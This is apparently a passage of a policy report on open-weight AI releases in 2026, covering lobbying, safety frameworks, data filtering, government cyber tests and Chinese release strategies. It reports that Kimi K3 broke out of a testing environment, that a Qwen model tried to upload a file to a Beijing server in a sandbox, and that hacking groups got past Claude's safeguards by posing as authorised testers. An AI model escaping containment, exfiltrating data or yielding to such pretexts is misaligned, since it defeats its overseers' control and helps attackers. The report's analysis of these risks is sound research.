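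OpenAI's political position is harder to read. It wasn't among the first 25 signatories of Nvidia's July 2026 letter against restricting open weights, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). Altman wrote the same day that he was "glad to see this" and wanted America to win with both open and closed models, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. OpenAI then signed the letter, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, and Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) included it among 32 signatories.

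At about the same time, Dean Ball, OpenAI's newly hired head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models would probably lead to "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public good. He argued that nobody could pay for frontier development if most people used AI for free. He later clarified that he wasn't calling on the government to discourage Chinese AI, and he and OpenAI said his remarks weren't company positions, according to Mint's *Top American AI execs sound alarm on Chinese models*.

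The New York Times reported that OpenAI was also privately working against Chinese open models. 凤凰网科技's *美媒：OpenAI游说美国限制中国开源模型，黄仁勋马斯克公开反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, says five people told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic had been raising concerns about these models with officials in Washington. It also says that OpenAI's allies quietly lobbied for restrictions while Altman supported open source in public. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* says more bluntly that both companies were lobbying to restrict Chinese models even though OpenAI had signed the letter.

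These accounts all rely on the Times and its unnamed sources, so they don't confirm one another, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the day before the letter came out that he hadn't taken part in any talks with the administration about banning Chinese open models, but he spoke only for himself. OpenAI later replied, in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, that open and closed models both have a role and that Chinese progress is a reason for a national framework. That reply doesn't deny the lobbying, and a national framework could well include limits on foreign models.

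OpenAI's public and private positions may be compatible. A company can support American open models and still want Chinese ones restricted, and the phrase "democratic AI rails" already suggested that preference in 2025. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public while cheaper Chinese models put pressure on its prices. The signatories asked policymakers for support, but the letter, at least in Xinhua's summary, didn't commit any of them to publishing anything. OpenAI signed it nearly a year after releasing gpt-oss, so it had few open releases of its own to lose if the government imposed limits.

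## Can a model with dangerous abilities be released openly?

OpenAI published gpt-oss only after judging it to be below the High threshold for dangerous abilities. A developer whose model exceeds such a threshold has to keep the weights private or find a protection that still works after strangers have downloaded them. Researchers have made some progress on such protections against biological weapons, though mostly in small models, and much less against hacking. Chinese developers have published weights without waiting for this research to finish. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 after a two-week security review, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November after trying to make it worse at cyberattacks.

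### Which rules forbid publication

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 contains the clearest ban on release. It covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Under it, Meta rates each model by how much it would help someone carry out any of a list of catastrophic attacks. If the model would help significantly, Meta rates the risk as high, limits access to a small research team and doesn't release the model until further work has lowered the risk to moderate. If the model would uniquely enable such an attack and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta stops developing it. Meta published a successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, alongside Muse Spark in 2026, and by October Meta was testing models under the Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

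The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to deploy a model at the High level if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, such safeguards are also required during development. For a closed model, OpenAI can use controls on its own servers, but these have no effect on a downloaded copy. A rule that only requires safeguards therefore amounts to a ban on open weights, unless the developer can build the safeguards into the weights.

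Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, has a similar effect. The company can deploy a model that has reached a "critical capability level" only after an internal body accepts its argument that the risk is under control. The framework also recommends levels of protection against theft of the weights. Publishing the weights would defeat that protection, so the framework appears to rule out open release of such a model, although no clause says so explicitly.

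The Chinese developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so the promise means little until the company publishes them. METR's 2025 comparison of 12 published company policies included none from China.

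The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a more detailed framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It sorts models into three zones. Developers can deploy green models normally, must control the deployment of yellow ones, and must suspend development or deployment of red ones. If controlling deployment means deciding who uses the model, only green models could have open weights. But the framework is voluntary, and the laboratory doesn't make China's strongest open models.

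| Rules | What happens above the threshold | Can the developer publish the weights? | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | No release until the risk falls to moderate | No | Stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards before deployment | Only if the safeguards survive publication | Inferred |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | An accepted safety argument and protection against theft | Hardly ever | Inferred |
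| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | No deployment if the company can't keep the risk tolerable | Depends on the company's own thresholds | Inferred |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Controlled deployment, then suspension | Not in the red zone, and probably not in the yellow | Partly stated |

All of these rules are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

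A model can't easily recall what it never learned, so a developer could remove dangerous documents before training begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at AISI, the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and elsewhere tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same general text, with and without material relevant to biological weapons. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, then a trained classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

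The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks but had far less knowledge of the dangerous topics. O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by retraining the models on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining, whereas refusal training is much easier to undo. By the study's measure, they were more than ten times as resistant as models that had received existing protections after training.

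The same study also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information given to it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against users who don't know what to look for, and less against those who already have the right documents, which the model can still read and reason about.

The small scale of the experiment is another reason for caution. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. An attacker with a million dollars, like the one OpenAI imagined for its malicious fine-tuning test, could also afford far more than 300 million tokens of retraining. OpenAI's milder filtering left gpt-oss about as good at biology as o4-mini. Its results probably differ from those in *Deep Ignorance* because it removed less data, but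 nobody seems to have repeated the stricter experiment on a near-frontier model.

Anthropic reported a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Its filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons material cut a model's above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by a third and preserved ordinary abilities. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov and colleagues tried to deal with documents that a filter misses by steering dangerous knowledge into a particular set of parameters during training and then deleting those parameters. That would let a developer keep the complete model for vetted users and publish the reduced one, but the experiments used small models.

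Hacking is a harder case than virology, which is a fairly separate subject that most customers can do without. A model that finds security flaws uses many of the skills that make it a good programmer. KrASIA made this point about GLM-5.3, whose maker, Z.ai, said it hadn't built a dedicated cybersecurity model. The ability appeared as Z.ai trained the model on longer and more varied software projects, where it learned to understand, debug and change complicated code.

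According to Axios, Z.ai deliberately had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model and reports that the cyber ability grew faster than the company expected. Both accounts can be true if cyber tasks were one part of a broad training programme. Z.ai could have left out the cyber practice, but the model would presumably still have gained some of the ability unless Z.ai also gave up much of the improvement in coding, which was the main selling point.

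### Making safeguards hard to remove

A developer could also leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and try to stop anyone from unlocking it. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues proposed repeatedly simulating an attacker who retrains the model, and adjusting the weights during training so that the attacker's retraining would fail. They reported that the protection held through thousands of retraining steps.

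Qi and colleagues re-examined this and a similar method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that modest changes to the attack could defeat the protection, and that even repeating the same attack with a different random starting point could change the result. Their study doesn't prove that durable safeguards are impossible, but it shows that they are hard to certify, because the developer has to anticipate every attack, while someone with the weights can keep trying new ones in private for years.

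Ordinary safeguards are much easier to remove. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that Anthropic's researchers weakened the refusals in GLM-5.3 and that the model could still do most of its normal tasks. NYU cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". He may be right about refusals, but his comment doesn't apply to material that the developer filtered out of the training data, because there is no safeguard to switch off. AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, but that several measures together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

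### The government tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 through its own services on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together in the interval. They published the results on 23 July as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a flaw to running its own code on the target's computer. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 24 percent. Kimi never reached the final stage, whereas the most cyber-capable models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

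The two institutes also tested the models on the simulated 32-step corporate network attack that AISI had used before. On average, Kimi got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the strongest American models to step 28.5. Kimi completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven of ten for the strongest closed models. The institutes concluded that Kimi can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it a way in.

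The assessment was preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the choice of tests, so the estimate of Kimi's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions keep those safeguards, so the measured gap between Kimi and the closed models is larger than the gap in what an ordinary user could get from them. Kimi's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the offensive work.

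Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November that Kimi K3 had broken out of one of AISI's testing environments. The model didn't then attack other companies, but researchers said at the time that the episode showed a lack of cybersecurity controls.

The assessment contains no recommendation for or against publishing the weights. Moonshot later published them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. Judging by these tests, Kimi K3 was clearly less dangerous than the best closed models but clearly more dangerous than any earlier open model. Both comparisons matter under rules like OpenAI's, because a model below a fixed threshold may be fit for release even if it is the strongest open model.

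### Z.ai's two-week delay

GLM-5.3 was released a month later and was much stronger. It scored 54 percent on ExploitBench, according to its model card, compared with 24 for GLM-5.2 and 32 for Kimi K3. Z.ai's figures for the two older models match those of the government institutes, which is some reason to trust its figure for GLM-5.3. Claude Fable 5 scored 78 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 77. On a separate set of 869 exploit tasks with a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 solved 130, GLM-5.2 solved 39 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293.

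Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in late August 2026, though some sources appear to put the release in October. The confusion comes largely from the headline of a 22 October EconoTimes article, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The article itself cites a statement by NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, that Z.ai released the model on 14 August and made the weights available two weeks later, which would be about 28 August. Ding and Anderson also give August, and the two-week delay matches what Z.ai had announced.

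During those two weeks Z.ai gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and claimed that GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights.

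This was a staged release in the strict sense, because Z.ai eventually lifted all the restrictions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the permanent restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai released the weights under the MIT licence and acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used them. One copy of the model card shows about 410,000 downloads in the previous month and 37 compressed versions made by other users.

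The two-week delay gave defenders little extra time. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a preparation period, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix flaws before everyone gets similar tools. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier on cyber, compared with Epoch's estimate of six to seven months. Two more weeks lengthened that four-month period by about 12 percent. The delay may still have helped the organisations Z.ai warned directly, but many companies take longer than two weeks to install a patch even when they know about it.

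Outside tests after publication showed that the review hadn't made the model refuse to carry out attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular, a security company, gave the official version 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun to make similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

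In a separate test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had memorized the original code. This memorization contributed to about 80 percent of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, so the test overstates how well the model would do on unfamiliar software. Irregular had seen the same problem in closed models, so comparisons between models may be more reliable than the scores themselves. Anyone using such scores to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold should account for memorization.

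Anthropic's tests suggest that memory doesn't fully explain the models' abilities. Kumari reports that researchers working with GLM-5.3 found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser engine and combined them into a working attack. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, for $20.40. Other researchers can check these claims by downloading the models.

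### Removing the cyber training: Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4

Moonshot tried a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on its own services on 24 October and released as open weights on 4 November. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training material and from the environments where it practised tasks, while keeping general programming skills. Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

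The precautions had a modest effect. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the published model, K3.1 Pro, succeeded 81.0 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions. The published model therefore failed about twice as often, but it still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified these results. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) adds that Moonshot admits the model can still identify security flaws but says it does so less well than other advanced models already available.

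Moonshot probably removed the data only from the later stages of training, since its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with a much larger amount of further training. Whatever K3 had learned about hacking from its original training text would then still be in the weights. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were resistant because they had never been trained on the material. Someone trying to restore K3.1 Pro's missing skill would therefore have a much better starting point than O'Brien and colleagues gave their simulated attacker. Moonshot could filter the original training data of a future model, but any loss of programming ability would carry over into every later version.

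Moonshot's launch came eight days after China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. The company can't have filtered the data and trained the model in that time, so it must have decided to filter before the proposal, though it may have known what officials were planning.

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, followed with Hy4 on 4 November. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that Tencent filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences), leaving content it considered defensive. Tencent said it would publish the weights and safety documents within days, and that its precautions also covered biological safety.

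Tencent's list shows how filtering can hurt defenders. Investigators use reverse engineering to work out what an unfamiliar program does, and Hugging Face needed an open GLM model for this work after its break-in. A model trained without such material would presumably have been worse at the job, even though it wouldn't have refused. Filtering also makes a model less useful to companies that run their own penetration tests.

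Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material struck a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that no existing method could eliminate the risk. That seems a fair judgment of Moonshot's results. Filtering appeals to developers mainly because it lets them keep publishing large, capable models, which they couldn't do if they withheld the weights or released only small models.

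### What attackers were using

In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described a campaign by a China-linked group it calls VAPOR PANDA. According to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), the group attacked several high-value targets with ARTEX, a program that connects a language model to hacking tools. The attackers used it with DeepSeek and another commercial model. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the campaign began on 17 October and targeted more than 200 organisations in under a fortnight. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had got inside nine of them.

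The targets were in at least 14 countries and included 19 US organisations, in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear power, according to The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. The system tried several routes into a network at once and switched to another when one failed, which probably let a single operator attack more targets than they could by hand.

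The campaign is weak evidence about open weights. A human operator gave the instructions throughout, and a Google threat researcher who commented on the campaign saw no evidence yet of hacking without a human in charge. CrowdStrike doesn't seem to have established whether the group ran DeepSeek from downloaded weights or paid for access through an API. If it used an API, the host could have monitored and blocked the group, and the case has little to do with open release. CrowdStrike also couldn't identify the second model.

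Price may have mattered as much as openness. CrowdStrike counted about 1.4 billion tokens of input in one intrusion, according to iTnews. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus. At those rates, 1.4 billion tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek and $1,190 with Opus. This is rough because real intrusions use a different mix of tokens and CrowdStrike's summary doesn't name the DeepSeek version. But a price of $1,190 per intrusion might well deter a petty criminal with hundreds of targets, though probably not a spy agency.

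Attackers also use closed models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) relays WIRED's report of a separate CrowdStrike finding that four groups attacked health care organisations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia, among others, between May and August. They mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek. All four got around the models' safeguards, often by claiming to be doing authorised security tests.

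Criminals can therefore still misuse a model whose weights are closed, but the developer can act once it notices the abuse. Anthropic told CBS News that it had banned and reported accounts that misused Claude, including in ways that could support biological weapons development, and used what it learned to improve its safeguards.

### How much does one more release add?

Supporters of open release often answer such cases with an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. In symbols, if H is the harm to expect in a year, the marginal risk of a release is

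H(with the release) − H(without it).

If attackers can already trick Claude into helping them or download GLM-5.3, a slightly weaker open model adds almost nothing to what they can do, and withholding it would mainly hurt honest users. This reasoning is a sensible way to judge a single release because it excludes harm that would have happened anyway. It was also one of OpenAI's two reasons for publishing gpt-oss.

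The result depends heavily on what "already" includes. The table compares GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, with several possible baselines, using the scores on Z.ai's model card.

| Baseline | Score | GLM-5.3's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, best open model in June | 24.4 | +30.0 |
| Kimi K3, open since the summer | 32.2 | +22.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, closed | 76.5 | −22.1 |
| Claude Fable 5, closed | 78.0 | −23.6 |

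GLM-5.3 was a large step beyond other open models, but it added no ability that the best closed models lacked. Moonshot's aim of not extending the "absolute frontier" compares a new model with the best closed ones, so a developer could meet it while publishing a model far more dangerous than any available for download. That comparison would be fair only if attackers could use closed models as freely as open ones. The four groups that deceived Claude show that some attackers can get a lot of help from closed models, but those groups risked losing their accounts and leaving records with Anthropic.

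The comparison is also incomplete when the strongest closed models are not publicly available. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had let only selected defenders use Mythos Preview, so the open model made a similar ability available to everyone else for the first time, at least on that test.

A more basic objection, which Wallace and colleagues raised when they tested gpt-oss, is that small additions accumulate. Let H₀ be the expected harm before a series of releases and Hₙ the harm after n of them. The marginal risks add up to

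(H₁ − H₀) + (H₂ − H₁) + … + (Hₙ − Hₙ₋₁) = Hₙ − H₀.

Small increases in capability can add up to a large one because every release raises the baseline for the next. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out within about three months. Under a hypothetical rule that lets developers publish a model if it beats the best open one by no more than 25 points on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 would pass because it scores 8 points higher than GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 would pass because it scores 22 points higher than Kimi K3. If the baseline had stayed at GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 would have failed by 5 points. A benchmark score doesn't measure harm, but the same thing happens with any limit whose baseline moves with the latest release.

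OpenAI's fixed threshold guards against this, but its framework still allows the baseline to move somewhat. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Even with these conditions, a release by the least careful company can give more careful ones a reason to relax their requirements.

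Supporters of open weights can reply that the benefits accumulate too. The signatories of the July letter, more than 70 companies by CBS News' count, argued that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers and that open models help people find and repair vulnerabilities. Amodei replied a few days later that he thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides can cite events from 2026, when Hugging Face used an open model to investigate a break-in and a China-linked group used DeepSeek to attack more than 200 organisations.

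But the marginal argument also applies to defenders. If a new open model adds little risk because attackers already have an equivalent, it also adds little for defenders, who have the same equivalent. The case for release then rests on ordinary benefits such as price, privacy and the freedom to adapt the model. Those can be considerable, but a developer could usually provide most of them with a filtered model.

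Better models help attackers and defenders at similar speeds in cybersecurity, but they help defenders much more slowly against biological weapons. A software company can use a model to find a flaw and send out a repair within days, whereas a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute. Filtering training data works better in biology, where the dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from what most customers want. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that the cyber abilities of models, "and soon the bio ability", would reach a point where they could do real harm. A developer that waits until then to filter its data will be too late for any model it has already trained.

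## Why do Chinese developers release their weights, and are they stopping?

In December 2026 most of China's leading developers were still publishing the weights of their best models. Alibaba was the clearest exception. On 16 November it launched its strongest model, Qwen4-Max, only through an API, and promised weights only for smaller models in the series. Moonshot and Alibaba had also put tighter licences on their largest open models, but Moonshot and Tencent both published new flagships that month.

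### The record since DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a research company in Hangzhou, published R1 in January 2025. R1 performed close to OpenAI's o1, which made Chinese open weights famous abroad. The table lists R1 and the main large models since then. Sizes are total parameters, though these models use only a small part of them at a time. Some standings come from an index by the company Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one score, and others come from the developers' own tests.

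| Launch | Model and developer | Size | Weights published | Licence | Standing against closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1, DeepSeek | 671 billion | At launch | MIT | Close to o1, a month older |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2, Moonshot | 1 trillion | At launch | MIT with an attribution clause | Behind the leaders, among the best open models |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max, Alibaba | Over 1 trillion | No | Proprietary | Alibaba's flagship at the time |
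| 24 April 2026 | V4-Pro, DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | At launch, final version in August | MIT | Three to six months behind |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | 27 July | Custom | Fourth on the index |
| 3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | August | Custom | Fifth on the index |
| 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3, Z.ai | — | About 28 August | MIT | Four to seven months behind on cyber |
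| September 2026 | V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek | 552 billion | At launch | MIT | Near Claude Opus 5 on coding, weaker on hard reasoning |
| September 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Xiaomi | — | September | — | Slightly ahead of GLM-5.3, according to Xiaomi |
| 24 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | 4 November | Custom | 93 days behind on 3 December |
| 4 November 2026 | Hy4, Tencent | — | 20 November | — | Second among Chinese models on the index |
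| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max, Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | No | Proprietary | Level with the leaders on one coding test, well behind on another |

Eight of the nine models launched from April to November 2026 have public weights. DeepSeek released V4 as a preview on 24 April, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* lists the finished version under the same MIT licence. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have published weights for any V4.1 model larger than Flash.

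Developers that promised weights have delivered them. Moonshot took 11 days to release the weights for each of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. Alibaba began selling Qwen3.8-Max through its API on 3 August and said the weights would follow the next week, according to noze's *Qwen3.8-Max*. Tencent promised Hy4's weights within days and published them on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). That 16-day wait was the longest in the table, but Tencent took only two days to release the weights for the smaller Hy4 flash, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026). The delays show no clear upward trend and are too short to protect much revenue.

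The published models look closest to the frontier on the tests their makers choose to highlight. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. The fuller results in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* are more mixed. On a scientific version of the same test, K3.1 Pro scored 38.1 and Astra 68.1. On Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 long sessions with real users, K3.1 Pro came first among open models but behind twelve closed ones. About two weeks later, Tencent (2026) claimed that Hy4 ranked first among open models on Agent Arena.

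### Too few chips to serve everyone

Chinese developers have trouble getting enough advanced chips, partly because of American export controls, and running a popular model takes a lot of them. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. In November, TechNode reported that DeepSeek users were running into chat limits, which DeepSeek blamed on a shortage of capacity.

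ITHome estimates that even a compressed copy of K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Holding it in memory would take at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, while gpt-oss-120b can run on one such chip. A busy service would need many of these 18-chip groups. If Moonshot publishes the weights, other companies can serve the users it lacks the computing capacity to serve. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot also released some of the software that makes the model efficient to run, including tools for operating many AI agents at once. That release is consistent with wanting other companies to take over some of the serving.

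DeepSeek has also made its models cheaper to run. V4.1-Flash is about a third the size of V4-Pro, and DeepSeek began sending all V4-Pro requests to it within days of the launch, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. Anyone who preferred V4-Pro could still run the downloaded weights or pay a host that did.

Chip shortages can't explain every release. Tencent has a large cloud business and still published Hy4. Shortages better explain the start-ups' releases, which suggests that a company that acquires enough computing power will have one less reason to release its weights. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, aims to build 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

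### Trust, talent and official approval

Many foreign businesses don't want to send their code or customer records to a Chinese company. Published weights let them run the model on their own machines or rent it from an American or European host. Some Chinese companies also want to run models privately. *Moonshot Open-Sources Kimi K2 Weights*, a short profile by the outside research firm Sacra, says Moonshot opened K2 partly because business customers in China wanted local control and partly because DeepSeek and other open developers had changed what buyers expected. These reasons are Sacra's interpretation, not an explanation from Moonshot.

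Running a model locally doesn't remove all distrust. In October the Canadian developer Cohere said that an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Cohere competes with Alibaba for business customers, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. A cautious company can also run such a model offline, which it can't do with an API.

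The companies' own statements stress openness and feedback more than money. Moonshot said it opened K3 to speed up the use of advanced AI and promote research on artificial general intelligence, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. In *Hy4 Preview*, the model card for an early 770-billion-parameter version, Tencent admits that the model over-checks its own work and says, "we would rather ship early and hear what breaks." It credits that approach for much of the previous generation's improvement.

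DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the fullest explanation for releasing weights in a 2024 interview. He argued that a closed model offers only temporary protection against rivals, so a company's lasting advantage is its people, and that talented engineers like to see others build on their work. DeepSeek had more freedom than most to act on this view because Liang's investment fund financed the company. A start-up that depends on outside investors has to show them that it can attract customers as well as admiration.

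Moonshot's investors include Alibaba and Tencent, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. Both sell cloud computing, so they can profit from Kimi's popularity even when Moonshot doesn't serve the users. This may make them more patient about open release than an ordinary fund, although their own models compete with Moonshot's.

Officials have encouraged open releases too. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* promoted Kimi K3 on the city's English-language website. Shen (2026), in the South China Morning Post in July, described open-weight models as crucial to China's technological race with the United States, and quoted researchers who thought Beijing might become warier as the models grew more dangerous. Official approval probably makes releasing weights safer for a company's reputation in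 China, but it doesn't oblige companies to do so, and some keep their models closed.

### Alibaba closes its flagship again

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and launched the model five days later. Alibaba promised in its press release that "open-weight, smaller-scale models from the Qwen4 series" would follow soon, according to TecAdmin, a website for system administrators. The press release gave no date for releasing Qwen4-Max's weights and no reason for withholding them.

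Stan describes the decision as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. TecAdmin disagrees because Qwen3-Max was also available only through an API. Model Production's *Alibaba open-sources Qwen3.8-Max*, an August newsletter article, supports TecAdmin's account by calling Qwen3.8-Max the first frontier model of its class to have its weights given away. Alibaba seems to have released weights from its top tier in the summer of 2026 and gone back to selling access by the autumn. It had also kept publishing large models below that tier, including one with 397 billion parameters in February 2026, according to the release list of Qwen, Alibaba's model team.

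Even in August, Alibaba kept some features of Qwen3.8-Max out of the downloadable version. The Qwen model card lists image input and the option to answer without a long reasoning step as features of the hosted version only, so customers who wanted them still had to go to Alibaba.

Alibaba released the first of its promised smaller models, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December, according to Eastmoney's *阿里开源Qwen4中等尺寸模型* (2026). It has 35 billion parameters, about one sixty-ninth as many as Qwen4-Max, and a compressed version runs on a single graphics card. *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026), published on Hugging Face the same day, describes the series as intelligence for people's own devices. Alibaba has therefore adopted the same policy as Google, which keeps Gemini's weights private and releases those of its smaller Gemma models.

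Alibaba loses little popularity by withholding Qwen4-Max's weights. It has published more than 460 Qwen models, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, and most users want ones that fit on their own hardware. TecAdmin estimates that Qwen4-Max would need well over a terabyte of graphics memory even when compressed, so hobbyists couldn't have run it anyway. The closure mainly affects hosting companies, researchers and large organisations that would have retrained the model. They can't retrain it through Alibaba either, because Alibaba doesn't offer fine-tuning for Qwen4-Max in any region.

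### Tighter licences on the largest models

Moonshot has changed its licence more gradually. It released K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added condition, which the programmer Simon Willison describes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2", which brought Moonshot publicity but no money.

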